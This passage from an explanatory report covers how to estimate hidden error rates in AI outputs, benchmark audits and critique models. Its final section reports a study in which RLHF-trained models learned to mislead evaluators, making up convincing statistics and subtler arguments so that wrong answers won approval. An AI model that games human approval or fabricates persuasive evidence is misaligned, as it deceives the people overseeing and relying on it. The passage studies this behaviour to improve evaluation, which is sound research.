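Experts who find no errors in a sample can still put an upper limit on the error rate. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* outputs is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*. The 95% upper limit is therefore about 3/*n*, a result known as the *rule of three*. A clean sample of 200 from the low-risk group would be consistent with an error rate of up to 1.5%, or 135 wrong outputs in that group. A claim that fewer than one output in 1,000 is wrong requires about 3,000 re-grades with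 no errors found.

*TensorBound* (Li, Sha and Chen, 2026) studies failures in which the software that runs AI models loses track of, for example, which data is stored where. Language models screened 7,509 public bug reports and security records and excluded 6,729. Two people then independently checked a random sample of 600 excluded records, without seeing the models' decisions, to estimate how many relevant records the models had wrongly excluded.

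They drew the 600 as three samples of 200. The first contained no relevant records, so by the rule of three there could still have been about 100 among all those excluded. The second sample contained three and the third contained one. Scaling up gives

$$6{,}729 \times \frac{4}{600} \approx 45$$

wrongly excluded records, with a 95% interval of 14 to 111.

Of the records the filter removed, 99.3% were irrelevant. But Li and colleagues found only 264 relevant reports among the records it kept, so the filter had missed about one relevant report in seven. The error rate among the excluded records was low mainly because relevant reports were rare, as cancers are in breast screening.

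Stratified sampling might have narrowed the interval. Every record went through two separate model reviews, which gave different results for 435 records. The excluded records among those 435 would have been an obvious high-risk group to sample separately.

### Combining expert grades with automatic ones

Experts are expensive, while an automatic grader can check every output but makes more mistakes. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two. The grader, which could be a critique model, judges all *N* outputs, and experts re-grade a random sample *S* of *n* outputs. Write *g*ᵢ = 1 if the grader calls output *i* wrong and *y*ᵢ = 1 if an expert does, with 0 otherwise. The estimate is

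$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S}(y_i - g_i).$$

The first term is the error rate according to the grader, and the second corrects it by the average difference between the experts' judgments and the grader's.

Suppose the grader calls 450 of 10,000 outputs wrong, or 4.5%. Experts re-grade a random sample of 400, including 20 that the grader called wrong. They confirm seven of the 20 and find three wrong outputs that the grader had passed. The grader therefore called 5% of the sample wrong and the experts called 2.5% wrong, so the grader's rate is 2.5 points too high. Subtracting 2.5 points from 4.5% gives an estimated error rate of 2.0% for all 10,000 outputs.

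The margin is about ±1.9 points, whereas the experts' 400 grades alone would give an estimate of 2.5% with a margin of ±1.5. Adding the grader makes the estimate less precise because the margin depends on how often the grader and the experts disagree, and they disagree more often (4% of the time) than outputs are wrong. A later version of the method gives the grader's judgements less weight when they aren't very informative. With the best weight, about a third in this example, the estimate is 2.3% and the margin is about ±1.3.

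The method helps more when errors are common. If 30% of outputs are wrong and the grader disagrees with the experts on 10% of them all, the margin of error with 400 expert grades falls from ±4.5 points to ±3.1. Without the grader, experts would need to re-grade more than 800 outputs to reach the same margin. The experts also check the grader on outputs from the same batch, which avoids the risk of relying on an accuracy figure measured on different outputs.

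### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software. Each task comes from a problem reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model sees the report and the code from before the fix. Its solution succeeds only if it passes tests that the model can't see.

Some of the original SWE-bench tests were unfair, and some task descriptions were too vague. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes how the company and 93 Python developers screened 1,699 randomly chosen tasks in 2024. Three people reviewed each task, and the 500 they kept became SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, later wrote that it was confident that only 5% to 10% of these were flawed, largely because of this screening.

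OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a second review of the benchmark's tasks. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress. It chose 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every issue they raised.

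At least 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had serious faults. In 49 of them, the tests required details of the solution that the description didn't specify. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. The other seven had various faults.

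If those 82 judgements are right, at least 16.4% of the 500 tasks are flawed, which is well above Epoch AI's range. The audit establishes only this minimum, because it didn't sample the other 362 tasks. If all of those are flawed, the overall rate is 89%. Applying the 59.4% to the whole set would be a mistake, because OpenAI chose the 138 tasks for being troublesome.

A modest random sample of the other 362 tasks would have narrowed this range a lot. If the engineers had reviewed 100 of them and found five flawed, the estimate would be about 18 flawed tasks among the 362 and 100 among all 500, or 20%. The margin would be about ±2.6 points, assuming the engineers judged every task correctly.

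The 59.4% figure also depends partly on o3's ability. A stronger model might have solved all 56 of the tasks in which the engineers found no serious fault and failed only the 82 flawed ones. Auditing the tasks that model failed would have given a rate of 100% for the same benchmark.

### SWE-bench Pro

In February, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but it withdrew the recommendation five months later. Scores on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its coding index in June, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

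OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automatic filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each one several times, running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final judgement. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%.

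This audit also counted faults that let wrong solutions pass, such as tests that barely check the requested feature. The engineers chose this as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents chose it for 4.1%. Some of the gap between the two totals may therefore come from different standards for how thorough a test must be.

The engineers first judged each task on their own and then could read the automatic analysis before choosing a label. The analysis probably helped them notice real problems, but it may also have made them more likely to agree that a task was broken, much as radiologists judge an old scan differently once they know what was found later.

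The other 445 tasks got no closer review, so the 30% leaves out any broken tasks that the filter missed. Prediction-powered inference could have accounted for these misses if the engineers had also reviewed a random sample of the unflagged tasks, since the filter had already checked every task. If they had checked 100 of the 445 and found nothing wrong, the rule of three would put the number missed at no more than about 13, and the engineers' figure at no more than about 36%.

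### FrontierMath

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark run by Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours to solve. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid but wanted people to check them before it published corrected scores.

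In June, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reported that Epoch AI had corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total. The share was similar for the 50 hardest problems (38%) and the other 300 (43%). The overall share may have risen from a third to 42% because people found errors that the first pass had missed, or because the final count included less serious ones.

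Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". A model submits a single answer to each problem and gets no credit for its reasoning, so a small slip in the problem or the official answer can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong. All models scored higher on the corrected version, but their ranking stayed similar. A benchmark with many errors can therefore still be useful for comparing models, even if it greatly understates how good they all are.

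The three audits differed in more than their results:

| Benchmark | How problems came under suspicion | Who judged them | What counted as an error | Flawed share of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | o3 didn't consistently solve them | At least six engineers, then a second team | Unfair tests or descriptions | At least 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro | An automatic filter flagged them | Agents and a researcher, and separately five engineers | Unfair tests or descriptions, and tests that were too easy to pass | About 30%, not counting what the filter missed |
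| FrontierMath | An AI-assisted review flagged them | People at or working with Epoch AI | Errors that needed a correction or removal | 42% |

Epoch AI reviewed all of FrontierMath, while the figure for SWE-bench Verified counts only flaws among problems that one model had trouble with. The last column therefore does not show that FrontierMath was in the worst condition.

### Errors that models' failures don't reveal

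Reviewing the problems that good models fail is an efficient way to find unfair tests, but a poor way to find tests that are too lenient, because models pass those. The audit of SWE-bench Verified reported no separate category for lenient tests. Because the audit reviewed failures, we would expect this even if the benchmark had many lenient tests.

The best model scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, which means it passed about 587 of the 731 tasks. If the engineers were right that 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones.

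*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an essay posted the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, describes an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks with help from the language model Claude. Lenient tests were among the most common faults. One task required that users be able to register without an email address, but every test supplied one. Another project's code had once mixed up "is one of" and "is not one of", and the benchmark's tests still required the mistaken behaviour, so a correct solution would fail. Because the tasks were a random sample, the count of broken ones could be extrapolated to the whole benchmark, unlike OpenAI's count, though people would first need to check Claude's judgements.

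A model can also pass an unfair test because it has seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. If a model has memorised the original fixes, its successes are weak evidence that the tests are fair.

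Experts also commonly use disagreement between two graders to decide which items to check, and this has a similar weakness. Bui and Mai (2026), in *Who Should Verify?*, studied two AI procedures for answering questions about 48 forecasts of electricity demand in Singapore. The procedures disagreed about only five. Checking those five was enough to prove that the procedures were equally accurate, since on the rest they were either both right or both wrong. But when Bui and Mai recomputed all 48 answers, they found that each procedure was right about only eight. Estimating the error rate therefore requires checking some of the agreements too.

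### When the experts are wrong

All of these calculations assume that the experts are right, and even a low rate of expert mistakes matters a lot when errors are rare. In the example with 10,000 outputs, if experts wrongly reject 1% of good outputs, that would account for both of the errors they found in the low-risk sample, and the residual error rate would be about 1.4% instead of 2.4%. If they instead reject no good outputs but miss 40% of the errors, the true rate is 4.0%, which is outside the margin of ±1.3 points because that margin covers only sampling error.

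The rule of three needs the same correction. If experts find only 60% of errors, finding none in a sample of 200 rules out error rates above 2.5%, not 1.5%.

In Li and colleagues' study, the two reviewers initially disagreed about eight of the 600 excluded records and, after discussion, judged four of the 600 relevant. They seem to have worked carefully, but each wrong decision would shift the estimate of 45 by about 11.

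OpenAI had a second team recheck the tasks that an engineer on the first team had flagged, which removes false alarms but can't find faults that every engineer overlooked. This makes the 59.4% more believable as a minimum. To estimate how many faults the first team missed, the second team would also have to review some of the tasks that the first team passed. OpenAI also has some interest in blaming benchmarks for its models' failures, so it would be useful for somebody else to repeat the review.

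Experts may disagree even about work that their own projects have accepted. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), software maintainers judged whether they would accept solutions to SWE-bench tasks. They accepted only 68% of the original human-written fixes, which the benchmark treats as correct. Some of those fixes may have been poor, but at least some of the rejections probably come from differences in taste or changing standards.

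METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, adjusts for this by dividing the acceptance rate for a model's solutions by 68%. If maintainers accept 34%, for example, the adjusted rate is 50%. The adjusted rate correctly estimates the share of good solutions only if maintainers reject good solutions by models and people equally often and never accept bad ones. If they accept a fifth of the bad ones in this example, only about 29% of the model's solutions are good.

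Experts who correct errors can also introduce new ones. Bui and Mai had language models review another model's answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions, 786 of which it had answered correctly. One reviewer, Haiku-4-5, corrected 98 wrong answers but changed 122 right answers to wrong ones, leaving 762 right. Mathematicians correcting a benchmark are presumably much more careful, but any of the 135 corrections to FrontierMath problems could have introduced a new error, so a random sample of the corrected problems would be worth re-grading.

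## Critique models run on training data rated flawless

Experts can usually re-grade only a few hundred outputs, and a company that trains a chatbot has far more than that. A critique model, or critic, can check all of them, so people need to check only the ones it flags. This makes it easier to find errors that the original reviewers missed. Estimating how many there are is harder, because the critic misses some errors and reports others that don't exist.

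### Training a critic on inserted bugs

OpenAI ran the first large test of a critic on approved training data. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that criticises ChatGPT's answers. Given a question and an answer, CriticGPT quotes the passages it flags and explains the problem with each.

OpenAI needed answers with known errors to train the critique model. Contractors inserted a subtle bug into code ChatGPT had written, then described the bug as if they had caught it in review. In the paper's example, a function should return several separate empty lists, but the altered version returns several references to the same list, so changing one changes them all.

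OpenAI asked the contractors to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. This rule made the bugs noticeably harder to find, though OpenAI didn't strictly enforce it. The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used the rankings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each answer. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote short reviews, but also because they didn't know some of the software libraries.

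A second test used naturally occurring bugs that raters had already detected in ChatGPT's code. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques of this code to human ones in 63% of comparisons. These bugs were less severe than the inserted ones and, as expected given their prior detection, easier for people to spot.

Neither set is a sample of escaped errors, because one contains bugs that were detected and the other contains bugs that were inserted. Inserted bugs may not resemble natural ones, which matters more than usual here because CriticGPT had been trained on inserted bugs. One version learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among those bugs.

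### Answers that one rater called flawless

OpenAI then ran CriticGPT on a large subset of the ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless. Most of these answers weren't code. Whenever the critic claimed there was a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the answers that a first rater had called flawless.

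The 24% covers only flawless answers that the critic flagged, and the paper doesn't report what share of the flawless answers that was, so we can't conclude that 24% of all the flawless answers were wrong. The 6% seems to cover flawless answers in general. The two groups of reviewers therefore judged different selections of answers, and only one group had help, so the comparison doesn't show that critiques help people find four times as many errors.

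Selection alone could produce both numbers. Suppose that 6% of the flawless answers are wrong and that anyone who takes a second look will notice. If the critic flags 25% of the answers, including all the wrong ones, reviewers will confirm a problem in 6/25 of the flagged answers, or 24%. Reviewers would have found the same errors without the critiques if they had simply rechecked the flagged answers.

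Help from the critiques alone could also produce these results. If the flagged answers are no more likely to be wrong than the others, then at least 24% of all the answers rated flawless are wrong, and raters without a critique notice at most a quarter of the errors. OpenAI could have distinguished these explanations by giving some reviewers the same flagged answers without the critiques.

### An earlier experiment on help alone

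Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI made a similar comparison in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). People looked for flaws in short summaries that answered a question about a text. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from a model. A model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote the rest, including some with a deliberately hidden flaw.

People reported a flaw in 54% of model-written summaries without the critiques and 78% with them. Selection can't explain this difference, because people with and without critiques judged summaries for the same questions. But people might have accepted whatever the model suggested.

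The misleading summaries are a better test because their writers had recorded the flaws they hid. People found these flaws 27% of the time without critiques and 45% of the time with them, so the critiques helped people detect real errors.

The writers also judged whether the reported flaws were valid. They accepted 73% of those that people found alone and 71% of those found with help. Because people with help reported more flaws, the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

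The model that wrote the model-written summaries was also the critic in this experiment. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but they improved even faster at criticising their own summaries. However, Saunders and colleagues found signs that even the large models could recognise some flawed answers without being able to explain the flaw. Such a critic may miss errors it has enough information to find.

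### From flagged answers to an error rate

The share of flawless answers that are actually wrong can be worked out from three numbers. Let *F* be the share of the answers that the critic flags, *C* the share of those flags that reviewers confirm, and *R* the critic's *recall*, which is the share of wrong answers in which it points out a real problem. If the whole batch has a residual error rate of *r*, the critic finds real problems in a share *rR* of the answers. These are the flags that reviewers confirm, which make up *FC* of the batch. Setting the two equal gives

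$$r = \frac{F\,C}{R}.$$

This is the seeding formula again, with confirmed findings divided by the chance of detection.

OpenAI published neither *F* nor *R* for the flawless answers, so any worked example has to assume them. Suppose the critic flags 500 of 1,000 answers and has a recall of 60%. Reviewers confirm 24% of the flags, or 120. Those 120 are 60% of the wrong answers, so 200 answers are wrong and the residual error rate is 20%. Without the recall, we would know only that the rate is at least 12%.

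The estimate changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Share flagged | Minimum error rate | Estimate with 90% recall | Estimate with 60% recall | Estimate with 30% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 8.0% | 16.0% |
| 50% | 12.0% | 13.3% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| 80% | 19.2% | 21.3% | 32.0% | 64.0% |

A company can tell which row applies by counting the answers its critic flags, but it usually won't know which column applies.

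The share of flags that reviewers confirm also depends on how cautious the critic is. Suppose a more cautious critic flags only 20% of the same answers, reviewers confirm 45% of its flags, and its recall is 45%. The estimated error rate is still 20%, although the confirmation rate has nearly doubled. The 24% confirmation rate therefore partly reflects how OpenAI set up its critic.

### Why recall is the unknown

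Nobody has a list of all the wrong answers, so researchers measure recall on known errors and hope it is similar for unknown errors.

In CriticGPT's case, it is hard to estimate the error rate from the known errors. Contractors deliberately chose bugs that critics tended to miss, so recall on the inserted bugs would underestimate recall on the flawless answers. But CriticGPT had trained on such bugs, and most of the flawless answers weren't code, which would make the estimate too high. For the flawless answers, OpenAI also used a cautious version of CriticGPT that made fewer false claims but missed more problems. The true recall may well have been low, and if so, the error rate would be far above the minimum.

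Recall also seems to be lower for errors that have already escaped a reviewer. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI code reviewers on 1,800 tasks, using bugs people had found in real projects. The best reviewer caught 79.6% of the bugs people had found before the code became part of the project, but only 64.2% of those found afterwards. Dividing the example's minimum of 12% by these two recall figures gives error rates of 15% and 19%. Neither recall figure covers bugs that nobody ever found.

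As with the SWE-bench Pro filter, re-grading a random sample of the unflagged answers would show how many errors the critic misses. In the example, 80 wrong answers remain after the reviewers have confirmed 120. If all 80 are among the 500 unflagged answers, a sample of 200 should contain about 32. But the graders would need to be much better than the original raters, because a rater and the critic have both already missed each of these errors.

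McAleese and colleagues also describe an experiment in which critics didn't help much. They collected solutions to hard programming problems and used automatic tests to find out which were correct. Contractors saw one correct and one incorrect solution and had 20 minutes to choose the correct one without running the code. Critiques from a model didn't significantly change how often they chose correctly. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve these problems correctly, while the critic got one attempt at each critique. An estimate based on easier problems would have greatly overstated the critic's recall on these.

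### Invented problems

The formula also assumes that reviewers confirm only real problems. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) notes that raters sometimes make mistakes after seeing problems that the critic invented. A confident explanation of a bug that doesn't exist can persuade a reviewer, particularly one who doesn't know the subject well.

The Rogan–Gladen estimator from the opening section can correct for this. If reviewers confirm a share *s* of the real problems and accept a share *h* of the invented ones, the share of the critic's flags that point to real problems is

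$$P = \frac{C - h}{s - h}.$$

*P* then replaces *C* in the formula for the error rate.

Suppose reviewers confirm 90% of real problems and accept 10% of invented ones. Then 17.5% of flags are right instead of 24%, and the estimated error rate falls from 20% to 14.6%. If reviewers accept 20% of invented problems, the estimate falls to 4.8%, and about 94 of the 120 confirmed problems would be invented. The estimate is this sensitive because most of the critic's flags are wrong, so reviewers have many chances to accept an invented problem. The minimum of 12% is therefore a true minimum only if reviewers reject every invented problem.

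Reviewers reject some false critiques. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT often deleted its comments, and their reviews contained fewer invented problems than the critic's own, but more than reviews by people working alone. One could measure *h* directly by showing reviewers false critiques of answers known to be correct.

### Mistakes in published AI papers

Published figures cover nearly everything the formula needs for scientific papers. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a critic based on GPT-5 on 2,500 papers that had passed peer review at two leading AI conferences and a journal. The critic looked only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions between a table and the text. One call to the model searched for mistakes, and a second removed those that looked like false alarms.

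The critic flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers, and an average of 4.66 per paper. Most were minor, but one invalidated three of the four main theoretical results in its paper.

The researchers checked 316 of the flags by hand and confirmed 263, so the critic's *precision*, the share of its flags that are right, was 83.2%. Many of the false alarms came from errors in converting the papers to text. In one case, the conversion dropped a square root sign, and the critic flagged the resulting formula.

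To measure recall, the researchers inserted 90 mistakes into copies of five of their own papers. The critic found 60% of them. The estimated number of mistakes per paper is therefore

$$\frac{4.66 \times 0.832}{0.60} \approx 6.5.$$

Applying the correction separately to each category of mistake gives 6.3. This is nearly the same because recall varied little between categories, ranging from 54% for wrong cross-references to 67% for mathematics.

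Bianchi and colleagues suggest that the uncorrected count of 4.66 is conservative. This is true only if the critic missed more mistakes than it raised false alarms, which means its recall must be lower than its precision. The researchers measured precision on 60 papers in which the critic had flagged at least one serious mistake, and precision could be lower on the other papers. If only 60% of all flags were right, the corrected estimate would equal the uncorrected count.

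The recall figure is also uncertain. Even if the 90 inserted mistakes were independent, the 95% interval would be about 50% to 70%, which gives 5.5 to 7.8 mistakes per paper. They weren't quite independent, because they came from only five papers. Real mistakes had also survived peer review and the scientists' own checks, so they may be harder to find than inserted ones, in which case even 7.8 could be too low.

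The critic flagged 3.8 mistakes per paper from the 2021 NeurIPS conference and 5.9 per paper from 2025. Longer papers don't explain all of the increase, since the count also rose when Bianchi and colleagues checked only the first ten pages. But the critic's recall or false-alarm rate may have differed for newer papers, and the researchers didn't measure either rate by year.

### Critics that review code at AI companies

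AI companies now use critics to review code every day. These critics run before people approve a change, so their findings concern the error rate before human review, not the residual rate. The findings are still evidence of how well critics work outside experiments.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe OpenAI's reviewer for Codex, its coding agent. They gave up some recall for higher precision because programmers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. This tradeoff makes sense for a reviewing tool, but it makes the tool's count of problems a worse guide to how many problems there are.

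Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The rate was 46% for comments on code written by Codex and 53% for comments on human-written code. These rates only approximate precision, because a programmer may ignore a real bug or make a harmless change just to satisfy the reviewer.

Trębacz and colleagues measured a newer model's recall on problems that an earlier AI reviewer from the same company had found and people had confirmed. The two models may well find the same problems, so the result probably overstates the newer model's recall on problems in general. The reviewer also found a smaller share of the known problems in Codex's code than in human-written code, possibly in part because the same underlying model writes Codex's code and reviews it. Trębacz and colleagues still conclude that the reviewer has so far remained similarly effective on both kinds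 of code.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a similar tool, in which several agents search a proposed change for bugs and then check the findings to remove false alarms. Anthropic's engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. This is impressive if they checked every finding, but findings they ignored may have counted as correct. InfoQ (2026) reports that the share of changes receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after Anthropic adopted the tool. This suggests that human reviewers had been missing many problems, although some of the new comments may not describe errors.

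Recall has varied widely across independent tests. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), several tools, including Codex and Claude Code, found about 40% of the issues that human reviewers raised. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) traced known bugs back to the changes that introduced them. The best systems found about a third of these bugs, and Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%.

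These figures aren't directly comparable with the 79.6% and 64.2% above, because the tests used different bugs and different models. The best systems' figures, combined with the minimum of 12% from the earlier example, would imply error rates from 15% to 36%.

### Judges that share a model's blind spots

A critic may also have lower recall on errors made by a model similar to itself. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested this in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* by planting errors in good answers to hard questions. In one example, they removed a condition from a database command so that it would delete all users instead of only the inactive ones.

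A model then revised each faulty answer twice, once with feedback that explained how to fix the error and once without. The researchers kept the cases in which only the revision with feedback fixed the error, and asked another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to judge which revision was better. The judge preferred the correct revision in 80.9% of cases when the much weaker Qwen3-8B had written both, but in only 54.6% when Gemini 3 Flash, which is closer to the judge's ability, had written them. Because ties counted as failures, a rate near 50% does not necessarily mean the judge was guessing, but it often failed to prefer the only answer without the planted error.

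This doesn't prove that the two Gemini models share particular blind spots. Gemini 3 Flash fixed about 86% of the planted errors without feedback, so the errors it failed to fix were probably hard for any model. In a follow-up test, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash judge Qwen's revisions. It chose correctly in 87.7% of cases where it had fixed the error on its own and in 72.2% of cases where it had needed feedback. Harder errors could again explain the difference. Whether the cause is shared blind spots or hard errors, the problem for estimating recall is the same, because a critic is likely to miss the errors that a similar, good model leaves in its answers.

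*Verification Mirage* (2026) separates the two explanations better. Six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written each answer. The analysis adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. All six judges were still more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models', with odds ratios between 2.32 and 8.53. For example, a judge that accepts 30% of other models' wrong answers would accept about 50% of its own at the lowest ratio and 79% at the highest.

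At the lowest ratio, such a judge would reject 70% of other models' wrong answers but only 50% of its own. If a company measured the judge's recall on other models' errors and then used the judge to check the judge's own answers, it would turn the minimum of 12% into an estimate of 17%, when the correct figure is 24%.

As with AI inspectors, using a model from another company might avoid only some of this. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) compared the mistakes of two kinds of AI judge. The overlap between their mistakes (Jaccard similarity) was 0.13 for one type of item and 0.50 for another. If two judges were each wrong on a fifth of items, independently, the overlap would be about 0.11. The overlap was greatest on the types of item where the judges were weakest, which is where a second critic would be most useful.

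*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested how well three strong models from different companies checked whether AI agents' work met a list of requirements, and found less overlap between their mistakes. The overlap averaged 16.1% for research tasks and 20.6% for coding tasks. This is encouraging, but the mistakes included false alarms as well as missed errors. In the coding tasks, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as requirements. A strict judge that raises many false alarms can share few mistakes overall with a lenient one, even if it misses most of the same errors.

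## An experiment on training a model for human approval

The answers that OpenAI rechecked with CriticGPT were training data, so any errors the raters missed could also affect the model trained on their ratings. Such training might even make the model's wrong answers more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge a model's outputs before and after RLHF. People accepted many more of the wrong outputs after RLHF. However, other researchers later examined the code and argue that faults in the training set-up caused much of this effect.

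### Two tasks with known answers

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages, mostly stories. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. For each question, the model had to choose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argue for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had established which answer was correct.

The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

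Wen and colleagues trained two small models, Llama 2 7B for the stories and DeepSeek-Coder 7B for the programs. Each first learned to imitate good examples, which produced the "before" model. Reinforcement learning then adjusted it to earn a higher reward, and the researchers tried three sources of reward:

- For the stories, a *task-specific* reward model had learned to predict how people judged answers and arguments about such passages.
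- A *general* reward model, also for the stories, had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' replies and pick the better one.
- For programming there were too few human ratings to train a reward model, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests.

The programming reward imitates evaluators in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Its correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two humans (0.63). The full set of tests correlated less well with human verdicts (0.49), so the evaluators' judgements matched a crude check better than they matched the programs' actual correctness.

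Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each story answer. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run the code on their own test cases. Wen and colleagues had hired 45 people for the stories and 20 for the programs, then dropped those who did badly in a trial round, including some who accepted any argument in the model's output. Evaluators didn't know which model had produced an output, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

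### Approval without correctness

Approval rose in all three set-ups, while correctness barely changed:

| | Stories, task-specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Wrong verdicts after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
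| Wrong outputs accepted after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

The last two rows give what Wen and colleagues call the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers fail to reject. This is 1 − *d* in the notation of the opening section.

They calculated it only on problems that both models got wrong. This makes the comparison very clean for the stories. Each question had only one wrong option, so both models must have chosen it, and evaluators were judging two arguments for the same wrong answer.

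About 100 of the 250 sampled questions qualified in each set-up. If the verdicts were independent, the rise from 46.7% to 70.2% has a margin of error of about ±13 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A few gullible evaluators don't explain it either, since 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more mistakes after the model was trained. The evaluators also didn't put in less effort. Those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

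### From approval to a residual error rate

The paper doesn't report how much of the approved work was wrong, but its figures allow an estimate. Let *A* be the share of outputs that evaluators approve, *C* the share that are correct and *E* the share on which the evaluator is mistaken. *E* consists of wrong outputs approved and right outputs rejected, so the share of all outputs that are both wrong and approved is

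$$W = \frac{A + E - C}{2}.$$

With the general reward model, approval rose by 9.4 points, the evaluators' error rate rose by 7.4, and Wen and colleagues report that correctness fell by 1.8. *W* therefore rose by (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8)/2 = 9.3 points, so nearly all of the extra approval went to wrong answers.

To get a residual error rate we also need the starting levels. About 52% of the answers were correct before training. If evaluators accepted 46.7% of all the wrong ones, 1,000 answers would divide up like this:

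| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 520 | 502 |
| Wrong answers | 480 | 498 |
| Right answers approved | 336 | 337 |
| Wrong answers approved | 224 | 317 |
| Total approved | 560 | 654 |
| Residual error rate | 40.0% | 48.5% |

Approved answers were wrong more often after training, although the rise in the approval rate from 56% to 65% would by itself suggest that the model had improved. Before training, 48% of all answers and 40% of approved answers were wrong. After training, the figures were 49.8% and 48.5%, so the evaluators' approval was now almost no evidence that an answer was right.

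The table implies that evaluators accepted 64% of the trained model's wrong answers. The reported rate of 70.2% covers only the questions both models got wrong. Working backwards from the 70.2% gives almost the same residual error rates, 41% and 49%.

The same calculation for programming gives a rise from about 46% to 59%, if we assume that 35% of programs were correct both before and after training. These rates are high partly because the tasks were hard for such small models, so we shouldn't apply them to chatbots in general.

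### How the wrong outputs changed

Both versions of the story model made up evidence, but the untrained model's inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, while the trained model's were more persuasive. In an argument about the effects of open-access publishing, the trained model made up official-sounding statistics that led an evaluator to agree with the wrong answer. The untrained model also sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other, which evaluators noticed easily. After training, the model's arguments were more consistent and their fallacies were subtler.

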